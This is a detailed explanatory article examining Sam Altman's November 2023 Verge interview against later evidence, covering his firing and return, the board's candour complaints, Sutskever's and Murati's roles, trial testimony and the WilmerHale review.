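# Sam Altman's November 2023 Verge interview on his firing and return to OpenAI

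## What was said in the interview, and how Altman came back

The board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday night. On Wednesday 29 November, the day he formally resumed the post, he and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, spoke by phone to Alex Heath, a reporter at the technology site The Verge. Altman would not say why the board had fired him, but he described how he came to return. He and Murati also made several unqualified claims about staff, safety and governance that can be checked against later evidence.

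The board had this power because of OpenAI's unusual legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the for-profit business that sold ChatGPT. They could dismiss the chief executive and had no shareholders who could remove them. Microsoft, the biggest investor, had no board seat. Altman said in March 2024 that directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman.

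### From the firing to the return

Those four signed the dismissal on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Hayden Field's report from the 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. That night Sutskever texted Altman to ask if they could talk the next day. Altman took the video call in a Las Vegas hotel. He told The Social Radars, a podcast hosted by old friends of his, that he could get no questions answered before the board published its announcement and cut off his email. The board's stated reason was that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, also resigned.

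Weekend negotiations over Altman's return collapsed. On Sunday night, 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman a new research group of their own. By Monday almost all the staff had signed a letter threatening to follow them there unless the board resigned. The usual count is 745 signatures out of about 770 employees, though Field reports more than 750. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

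Shear threatened to resign unless the directors who had hired him produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle", which 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* quoted in full. Altman would return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. The company made his return official eight days later, as Metz (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*.

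### What Altman wrote that day

Altman's best-known words about Sutskever come from his return memo to staff, and he said nothing similar in his interview with Heath. In the memo, which OpenAI published on its site with a message from Taylor, Altman wrote that he loved and respected Sutskever and had "zero ill will towards him". He said Sutskever would leave the board and that the two were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI".

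Altman spent most of the memo thanking people, including Shear, Murati, Brockman, Microsoft's executives and the directors who had fired him. He told the leadership team that it was "clearly ready to run the company without me". His first priority was research and safety work, and his second was products and customers. The third was for the new board to find more directors, improve the governance structure and oversee an independent review of the firing. In his message, Taylor repeated the promise of a review and confirmed that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board.

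On X, Altman (2023) also defended D'Angelo, whose company has its own chatbot and is an OpenAI customer. He wrote that D'Angelo had always been open about the possible conflict of interest and had even offered to leave the board over it. In the same posts, he conceded that there had been "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board". Heath brought up that phrase a few minutes into the call.

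### The interview, in order

WBU's *Sam Altman seems to admit the existence of "new secret AI project"*, a repost on an Albanian university's blog, reproduces nearly the whole conversation. Apart from minor differences such as "gonna", its wording matches the passages quoted in PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* and BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him*.

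Heath began by asking Altman why he thought he had been fired. Altman answered that the board was going to run an independent review, which he very much welcomed, and that he was "looking forward to learning more". When Heath asked why the board had said it lost trust in him, Altman said that was a better question for them. Heath also asked about the misunderstandings Altman had just mentioned on X, but Altman did not feel ready to talk about those. He said he expected to be happy to discuss it all some day, "but not now". When Heath asked what was stopping him, he said he wanted to let the review run and not interfere with it.

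This is a respectable reason, since the reviewers would be questioning Altman and many of the people who worked for him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is generally no admirer of Altman, thought the silence wise and honourable in *OpenAI: Altman Returns*. But Altman was not entirely silent. He had publicly described his dismissal for lack of candour as a set of misunderstandings the same afternoon, which was already taking a position on it.

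Heath then asked why Sutskever had changed his mind. Murati answered, "We don't know. You'd have to ask Ilya that." WBU's repost leaves out Heath's question, so her reply comes right after Altman's refusal to discuss the firing and seems to mean that neither of them knew the reason for it. PC Gamer counted five opening questions on the firing and the repost has four, which is consistent with one having been left out. The omission matters for judging Murati's honesty, because in this answer she claimed not to know why Sutskever had switched sides, not why the board had acted.

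Altman was more forthcoming about his return. Some of the directors had called him on Saturday morning to ask if he would talk about coming back, and at first he felt defiant, hurt and angry. Then he thought about the company, the staff and the partners who had bet on it. "It took me a few minutes to snap out of it," he said. Heath asked him to confirm that the board had asked him ("Yeah") and that he had hesitated ("Not for long").

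Heath asked how much the employees' support had mattered. Altman did not really answer. He said the team had come out stronger and more unified, and that "we did not lose a single employee, a single customer." He added that the products had stayed up and new features had shipped throughout. When Heath asked whether he wanted his board seat back, Altman warned that his answer would sound like a PR talking point, and said it was not his area of focus.

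Altman spoke most frankly about governance. When Heath asked whether the nonprofit structure would change, Altman again referred him to the directors but added, "Clearly, our governance structure had a problem." He said that fixing it would take a while and that expecting an answer now was "totally unreasonable". Heath objected that the public had heard only vague accounts and that the dispute looked like disagreement rather than malfeasance. Altman replied that designing good governance for such a technology was "not a one-week question" and needed debate and outside views.

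Heath asked whether OpenAI's approach to safety was changing as a result of these events, and Murati answered, "No. This has nothing to do with safety." His question was about future practice, but her second sentence reads most naturally as a claim about the cause of the crisis, which Altman had just declined to discuss. BGR read it that way and put the claim in its headline.

The interview then turned to Q*, the reported name of an internal project said to have produced a model that could solve grade-school mathematics. Press reports had linked the project to the firing. Altman said he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak" and spoke generally about rapid progress and the work of making it safe. PC Gamer noted that calling a report a leak is not the same as calling it false, and the headline on the repost presents the remark as close to an admission. The remark confirms that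 something leaked, but it does not support the idea that Q* had anything to do with the dismissal.

Heath finished by asking what Altman had learned. Altman said he had only a long, rambling answer. Moments after they hung up, he called back with a better one: "I learned that the company can truly function without me". He said he was glad to be back but no longer felt that the company needed him, and he took some credit for having picked or trained good leaders.

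Altman had written much the same in the memo. It is unobjectionable as a compliment to colleagues, but hard to accept as a description of November 2023. Nearly everyone at OpenAI had threatened to leave if he stayed away, and four months later he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that "my company very nearly got destroyed". The products did keep running for five days, but that supports a much smaller claim than the one he called back to make.

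### Who called whom

In Altman's account of the Saturday call, the directors approached him and he wavered only briefly. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that readers could believe this or not, and that nobody outside knew what else Altman had been doing behind the scenes, though more is known now.

The first part of Altman's account holds up fairly well. Heath recalled in *Why OpenAI employees were posting all those heart emojis* that The Verge broke the news that Saturday that the board was asking Altman to return. Private messages that came out at the trial also support it. Field describes 78 texts between Altman and Murati from the Sunday evening to the Monday morning. When Murati told him that the directors were now convinced he could not be chief executive, he asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". This is still Altman's own account, but he wrote it during the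 crisis to someone who was talking to the directors herself, and she did not correct him in the exchange as Field reports it.

Altman has also told the story consistently, though his repeating it does not corroborate it. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) reports that at Davos in January 2024 he called the day of the firing "wild" but gave few details. That March he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that two directors had called him on the Saturday morning, said they had not meant to destabilise things, and asked to talk about his coming back. In December he told The Social Radars that two directors had called that morning. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Quartz relayed in January 2025, that the request came almost immediately.

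Heath's interview leaves out what happened the night before the call. Altman told the Lex Fridman Podcast that on Friday evening he heard from OpenAI's executives that "we're going to fight this". On The Social Radars he said that the executives had been pressing the board for answers without success, that people had started quitting, and that a group of them met with him that night. So the two directors were already facing a revolt when they called him. The interview doesn't explain what led to the call, and a reader could easily conclude that the board had simply changed its mind.

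Altman also had organised help. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 on a "government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house, where Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and a team of lawyers worked on getting him reinstated. Some of this was already public, since Altman had thanked Chesky in the return memo. He later credited Chesky and the investor Ron Conway with saving the company and said they had "stopped me from making several mistakes" (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says Airbnb's CEO and a 'legendary' VC saved OpenAI*). None of this contradicts the phone call, because the directors could have rung first and then faced a campaign for the rest of the weekend.

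The interview's "few minutes" is misleading. Altman may well have decided within minutes that he wanted his job back, but he did not say yes. In the March 2024 version, he told the directors "here's the stuff I would need". In the December version, he first said "Absolutely not", then gave an ultimatum, "I will come back if all of you resign right now." He said he was not proud of it, and that if he had offered to negotiate a board he could work with, the matter "would've been done that morning". I see no reason to doubt him. People usually believe a story that does its teller no credit, and The New Yorker likewise reported that he insisted several times that everyone who had backed his removal resign.

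 An admission that costs the speaker something deserves more weight than one that flatters him.

His terms also help to explain what happened that Sunday. Altman has said he was angriest when Shear was appointed, which he described to Bloomberg as "real deception" because he kept hearing that a deal was nearly done. The trial texts make the appointment look less sudden. According to Field, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration". Altman said that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it did not work, and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". Both sides seem to have been preparing for the talks to fail.

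By then Murati no longer supported the board either. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had rehired Altman while she was interim CEO, and the texts indicate that D'Angelo knew.

The texts also complicate Altman's account of the staff letter. He told The Social Radars that about 95% of employees signed it while he was asleep after taking a sleeping pill. That may be true of the signatures, but the texts show that he knew about the letter and discussed when to use it. He asked Murati whether it was time to send it to the board, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter". This is relevant to a question he avoided in the Verge interview, about how much the employees' support had counted.

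### "We did not lose a single employee"

Altman's claim that OpenAI had lost nobody was about right on 29 November, but he was wrong to tell Heath that it held "throughout this whole thing". Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, and dozens more announced that they were leaving when the board appointed Shear. In his own memo, Altman thanked "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" and was happy that they "have rejoined", which means that they had left. He also worded the claim more carefully there, writing that the company had lost nobody "now that we're through all of this". Sutskever was still an employee on the day of the interview, but his future at OpenAI was unsettled.

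For customers there is only Altman's word. He made the claim in both the memo and the interview and gave no figures in either.

The unity did not last. Sutskever left in May 2024 to found his own AI company. That September, as Murati was also leaving, Fortune (2024) wrote that the staff's November slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", was "aging poorly".

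## Why the board fired Altman, and Sutskever's part in it

The directors who fired Altman have never pointed to one decisive act. In video testimony shown to the jury in May 2026, Toner said the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", Fortune (2026) reported. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. This makes his phrase "real misunderstandings" hard to test, since almost any single incident could be one. It helps to ask who witnessed each incident, because much of the evidence against Altman reached the board through Murati. She told Heath on 29 November that the affair had "nothing to do with safety".

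### What the directors saw for themselves

Toner gave her first long account in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She also cited Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, inaccurate information about safety processes, and an attempt to push her off the board.

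The ChatGPT story is weaker than it sounds, because the complaint concerns silence rather than a false statement. When a lawyer later asked Toner in a deposition whether the release had surprised her, she said no, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Her deposition was among the thousands of pages of evidence that the court unsealed in January 2026. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, picked out the passages on the firing.

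The startup fund is a better example. It invested in young AI companies, and OpenAI's engineers gave those companies time and expertise. According to Toner, D'Angelo was at a dinner where other founders and investors asked him about possible conflicts of interest. He emailed the board to understand the fund's structure, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned it. Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner's testimony treats his ownership of the fund as "a financial stake" in it, though the two aren't necessarily the same. Even so, the directors should not have had to learn of his ownership because of questions raised at a dinner.

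Toner also said that in April 2023 Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. The board had already agreed that the unacceptable conflict was involvement with a company training its own competing models, and D'Angelo's chatbot ran on models made by others. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director caused communication problems inside OpenAI. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about it. Toner later learned that Altman either never did or only complained that D'Angelo's product carried a competitor's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to pay attention.

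She was also troubled that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman, while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. Three directors objected and Altman dropped the idea. Because he had told them about it, the episode is evidence of poor judgement about board independence, not of concealment.

There was also the attempt to remove Toner from the board. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Altman had reason to be annoyed. Even Sutskever, who was not his ally by then, called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported asking her to leave. McCauley had a narrower complaint. She testified that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously go. If McCauley never said it, Altman was using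 an invented opinion from one director against another, which is difficult to explain as a misunderstanding.

McCauley confirmed six such incidents in her deposition:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He told the board that OpenAI's safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's leading model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 had gone ahead in India without safety-board review.
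- He did not tell the board about ChatGPT before its release.
- He misrepresented what she had said about Toner.
- He wrongly said that the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, did not need safety-board review.

The wording is mostly that of a lawyer, who put the incidents to McCauley one at a time. She agreed to each, with small qualifications. She said the failure to add a safety expert had "exacerbated" existing concerns. On GPT-4 Turbo, she said the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", so she was relying on somebody else for this point.

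### The Sutskever memos

The screenshots came from Sutskever, as he explained in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, excerpted in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had been telling the outside directors about his concerns, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever then wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman.

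Sutskever's memo on Altman was 52 pages long. He also sent the board a separate memo criticising Brockman, so a higher page count may include both. He sent the Altman memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

Accounts differ on how long Sutskever had been working toward Altman's removal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives a year in its title, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* gives months. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering the removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removing Altman had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which eventually happened through a series of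 departures.

Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, questioned Sutskever about the memo section by section and seriously weakened it by showing how much he had taken from Murati without checking. Most or all of the screenshots had come from her. The memo alleged that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who said she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati had also told him that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. He put that in the memo too, and it "didn't occur" to him to check with Brockman. The memo suggested that the board might talk to certain senior staff, but Sutskever did not know if anybody had, and he had never discussed it with the other directors.

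Sutskever said he had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it". He now regarded secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. But he did not take the accusations back, and when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he answered no.

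Some of what Sutskever wrote was firsthand. In a section on the researcher Jakub Pachocki, he said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also drew on documents by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the material as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei had left by early 2021, so his complaints about his own time at the company could not have come from Murati's 2023 screenshots, and his testimony is useful mainly because it covers that earlier period. However, he is a direct competitor of Altman's and had quarrelled over who should run OpenAI's research, making demands that Sutskever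 thought unfair.

### What Murati had contributed

Besides the screenshots and the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe, Murati gave Sutskever texts between Altman and Brockman and a copy of her own review of Altman. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo. At the trial he said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE. Murati had also spoken to the directors. According to Field's report, Toner testified that these conversations were "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam" and complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her own team this.

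The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had raised concerns with the board. Murati replied in a message to staff that she had never gone to the board with feedback about Altman. She wrote that she had answered individual directors when they came to her, and had told them only what Altman already knew.

Part of the reply is accurate. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints that apparently went to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly instead of letting her hear them from others. So he did know what she thought of his management. The reply is also consistent with directors having approached her first. But it doesn't mention Sutskever, a director to whom she had given most of the file. And the Y Combinator story was an allegation about Altman's past, not feedback she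 had given him.

In video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviews models before release. Asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*), she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever and McCauley had both relied on her for their accounts of the incident, so her testimony did not add an independent source, but it was given first-hand and under oath.

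According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she also testified that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person". But she described her concerns as "completely management related". She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her.

### Whether it had to do with safety

That last answer is probably the best defence of what she told Heath, since a chief technology officer whose boss misreports the lawyers' advice could honestly describe it as bad management. Shear said something similar on X the day after his appointment as chief executive, writing that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI's summary of the later review by the law firm WilmerHale contained much the same conclusion.

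The evidence mostly supports those who say the firing was not about safety, if "safety" means a dispute over how fast to build AI or whether a product was too dangerous to sell. None of McCauley's six incidents was a decision to train or release a model that the directors had judged unsafe. The closest was the deadlock over a new director. The board had considered four people known for their work on AI safety, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed candidates with startup experience. Some employees thought the company was putting products first, and Rosie Campbell, who worked there from 2021 to 2024, testified to that effect. But the directors did not give this as their reason for firing Altman.

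The evidence does suggest that the directors distrusted what Altman said about safety checks. Three of the six incidents concern safety-board review. In two of them, Altman is accused of saying something untrue about it, and in the third, the Indian test, of keeping quiet. Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through its search engine Bing before the review, according to Campbell's testimony as summarised in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). Although the release was Microsoft's, the directors faulted Altman for not telling them about it.

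Nobody has shown that any of this led to the release of a dangerous model, and Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the review. But part-time directors of a nonprofit do not test models themselves. They depend on the chief executive to tell them whether the checks took place. The complaint about candour is therefore also a complaint about safety, because directors who cannot believe the chief executive have no way of supervising it.

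Murati was in a position to know this, because the memo had a section on Altman lying to her about the safety board, and she had supplied every screenshot in it. Early on 20 November, she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. She added that they did not care if everyone quit, because they did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that OpenAI exists to build safely). Nine days later she told a reporter that the affair had nothing to do with safety. That was wrong, though she could fairly have said that it was not a dispute over the pace of research.

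There is no good evidence that Q*, the reported mathematics breakthrough, contributed to Altman's firing. It is not among McCauley's six incidents and does not appear in the released pages of Sutskever's deposition.

### Sutskever's reversal and departure

Murati had told Heath to ask Sutskever why he changed sides. Musk's lawyers eventually asked him, and he answered, "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". He had badly misjudged how the staff would react. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer the firing, but had not expected them to feel strongly about it either way.

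Over the weekend, he had also come to disagree with the other directors. By his account, on the Saturday or Sunday the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, while the others were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles. He also recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think the board was facing them.

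Money is a less flattering explanation. A text from Lightcap during the crisis implied that Sutskever's vested shares were worth about $4 billion. Musk's lawyer asked him whether he had worried that Saturday about losing his equity, and he said he had not. His answer can't be checked, though his later conduct counts somewhat in his favour. By the time of the trial his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, and he still testified against the company's chief executive. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

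Sutskever's reason for switching sides does not imply that he had come to believe Altman. Murati gave nearly the same reason. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would very likely have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back, as the Chinese site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). The two executives who had built the case against Altman both helped reinstate him, and both said they did so to save the company.

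Despite the warmth of Altman's return memo, Sutskever left OpenAI less than six months later, in May 2024. He had been helping to lead the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. His exit revived the question "What did Ilya see?", which had circulated since the firing and which Fortune (2024) used as a heading. Judging by his deposition, he had mostly seen screenshots, rather than the frightening new model that people asking the question tended to imagine.

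Sutskever said he left OpenAI because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. He announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024. By October 2025 he and Altman had not spoken for ten months or a year. At the trial he stood by his part in the firing and linked the firing to safety more openly than he had in the released parts of the deposition. He said that the way Altman behaved would not help anyone reach an ambitious goal, and he counted building AGI safely as one.

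### Altman's later explanations

Altman had told Heath he would be happy to talk about it all some day. Under questioning by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo in May 2026, he again spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He called himself an honest and trustworthy business person and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial, says Musk wanted control* (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a culture of lying. Asked if he always told the truth, he said he typically did but had told the occasional lie.

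Altman's denial is about his intent, and it is plausible for a few of the incidents. He may have thought that ChatGPT was too minor a release to bring to the board, or that his name on the startup fund was a formality. The denial is harder to apply to the three incidents in which he allegedly told colleagues something false about what other people at OpenAI had said or decided. These concerned the lawyers' advice on GPT-4 Turbo, the approval of the GPT-4 enhancements, and McCauley's opinion of Toner. One of these might be an honest mistake, but "misunderstandings" does not explain all three very well, and Murati and McCauley have each disputed one of the statements under oath.

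Altman has also questioned whether the board gave its real reason. The Daily Journal reported that when he testified about the finding that he had not been consistently candid, he said, "I do have doubts that was the full reason", and added that the directors "asked me to come back the next morning". The directors did call him, but that is poor evidence of another reason, because the revolt already under way is enough to explain why they would ask him back even if they distrusted him.

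## The independent review of the firing

In 2026, Altman told the court that he doubted the board had given its full reason for firing him. This contradicted a review he had once welcomed, in which the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons. PC Gamer reported that in November 2023 Altman had cited the coming review as his reason for telling Heath so little. Waiting for the review made sense for the public too, provided that it was independent and that people outside OpenAI learned what the lawyers found.

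### Who ordered it and who oversaw it

Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker said in an April 2026 Verge interview, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, that the outgoing directors who had fired Altman demanded the investigation as a condition of their departure. The review Altman told Heath by phone he "very much" welcomed was therefore a concession to his opponents. He may have welcomed it sincerely, but the interview with Heath gave readers no indication that the directors had demanded it.

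In the return memo, Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would all oversee the review. By 8 December, OpenAI had added an update to the same web page in which Taylor announced a Special Committee of only himself and Summers. Leaving out D'Angelo was sensible, because he had voted to fire Altman and the lawyers would need him as a witness. Taylor wrote that the committee chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale after interviewing several leading law firms.

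There is more dispute about how the two committee members got their seats. Farrow called them "the two board members Sam helped install". The day after the deal, Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board". Taylor and Summers later replied that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both accounts can be true, since the two sides negotiated the seats and neither could impose its choices.

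Taylor and Summers were still in an awkward position. They had joined the board under an agreement made mainly to bring Altman back, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave if he didn't return. If the lawyers had found that he deserved to be fired, the two directors would have had to undo that agreement and risk losing the company's employees. They could have done so, but they had strong reasons to hope they wouldn't need to.

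In his memo, Altman listed the new board's tasks, including the review, and wrote that he looked forward to "working closely with them on these crucial steps", though he told Heath the same day that he didn't want to interfere. He may have been thinking only of the other tasks, recruiting directors and improving governance, but as the person under review he should have kept his distance from it. He wrote that the steps were meant to give people confidence in "the stability of OpenAI", and Taylor's message likewise presented the review as part of stabilising the organisation.

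Simon Gaugush, a lawyer with no part in the case, told Bloomberg Law that the inquiry "feels more like a showpiece" meant to restore the confidence of investors and employees, according to Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law*. He said this before WilmerHale had reported anything, so he was judging OpenAI's motives rather than the firm's work. WilmerHale also had a reputation to repair at the time, after criticism of how it had coached two university presidents for a congressional hearing.

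### What the lawyers did

The review lasted three months. According to OpenAI's announcement of 8 March 2024, WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, the board's advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. The firm looked at the management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, and at others it found itself. Toner and McCauley both took part, and Taylor and Summers said that the two women gave "ample input".

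That is a substantial amount of work, and much more than the prior board did before it acted. *An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, complained that the inquiry was "narrowly scoped to the firing" and that the investigators were not offering witnesses confidentiality, but both claims are hearsay from an unnamed source. OpenAI's own description partly supports the claim about scope, since it says the committee hired the firm to review "the events concerning" the removal of Altman and Brockman. But OpenAI also said that the lawyers had the authority for a comprehensive review, and the issues the lawyers say they covered go well beyond the events of one weekend.

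If true, the complaint about confidentiality would matter more. Many of the witnesses worked for Altman, who was back in charge, and almost all of them had publicly opposed his dismissal. An employee with a damaging story would have wanted to know who would hear it. OpenAI said many employees cooperated, but that doesn't show how freely they spoke.

### What OpenAI published

The public got a summary of about 400 words, and the findings take up roughly half of it. WilmerHale found that:

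- A breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The prior board's public post that day "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons.
- The directors believed that firing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.
- The decision did not arise from worries about whether products were safe or secure, how fast development was moving, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and business partners.
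- The directors acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The Special Committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board, which at the time consisted of the committee's two members and D'Angelo, declared its full confidence in both men. Altman regained his board seat the same day.

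Later sworn evidence, including Sutskever's admission that the board had rushed, supports several of these findings. ABC7 News reported that at the trial Altman criticised the handling of his removal, which WilmerHale had already found to be a problem. The summary seems accurate on the points it covers.

Both sides could easily use the review to support their position. The directors who had fired Altman could point out that they had told the truth about their reasons and had been entitled to act on them. Taylor told reporters that the review had found they "acted in good faith", according to OODALoop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Altman's supporters could reply that the board had not investigated properly and that nothing he had done required it to fire him.

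The two readings are compatible because neither finding answers whether Altman misled the directors. The finding that the board described its reasons accurately is about what the directors believed, and a board can honestly report that it has lost confidence in a chief executive who has told it no lies. Conduct can also be seriously wrong without requiring dismissal. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) therefore went too far in writing that the review had found "that the board should not have fired Altman", since WilmerHale found only that the board did not have to fire him. The article was right that OpenAI had not explained where the loss of trust came from.

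One commenter under Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) guessed that lying to a board would mandate removal, so the lawyers had presumably found no evidence of lies. This inference holds only if the lawyers applied the same standard, and OpenAI never said what standard they used. "A breakdown in trust" could result from a dishonest chief executive, a suspicious board or both.

In a joint statement responding to the summary, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. The published findings neither confirm nor refute the charge that Altman had done these things.

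### How the new directors used the review

The argument resumed in May 2024, when Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that Taylor and Summers answered in the same magazine four days later. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account and said the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of" AI safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman. The main passages of their reply appear in the discussion that followed Mowshowitz's post.

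This goes further than the WilmerHale finding they quoted in support, which referred to "product safety or security". As the evidence on GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo suggests, directors can believe that a product is safe enough and still object to being misinformed about who checked it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, accused Taylor and Summers of attacking a straw man, because the prior board had cited candour as its reason and had never claimed an immediate safety emergency. Mowshowitz had made much the same point about an earlier response from Taylor. He thought WilmerHale's conclusion was "technically correct" and noted that hardly anything in Taylor's response contradicted Toner's allegations.

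Taylor and Summers did address one of her allegations, that the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. They said that OpenAI had released it as a research project and that the underlying model had already been available for more than eight months. This is a decent explanation of why Altman might not have thought to tell the directors, but not a denial that he failed to tell them.

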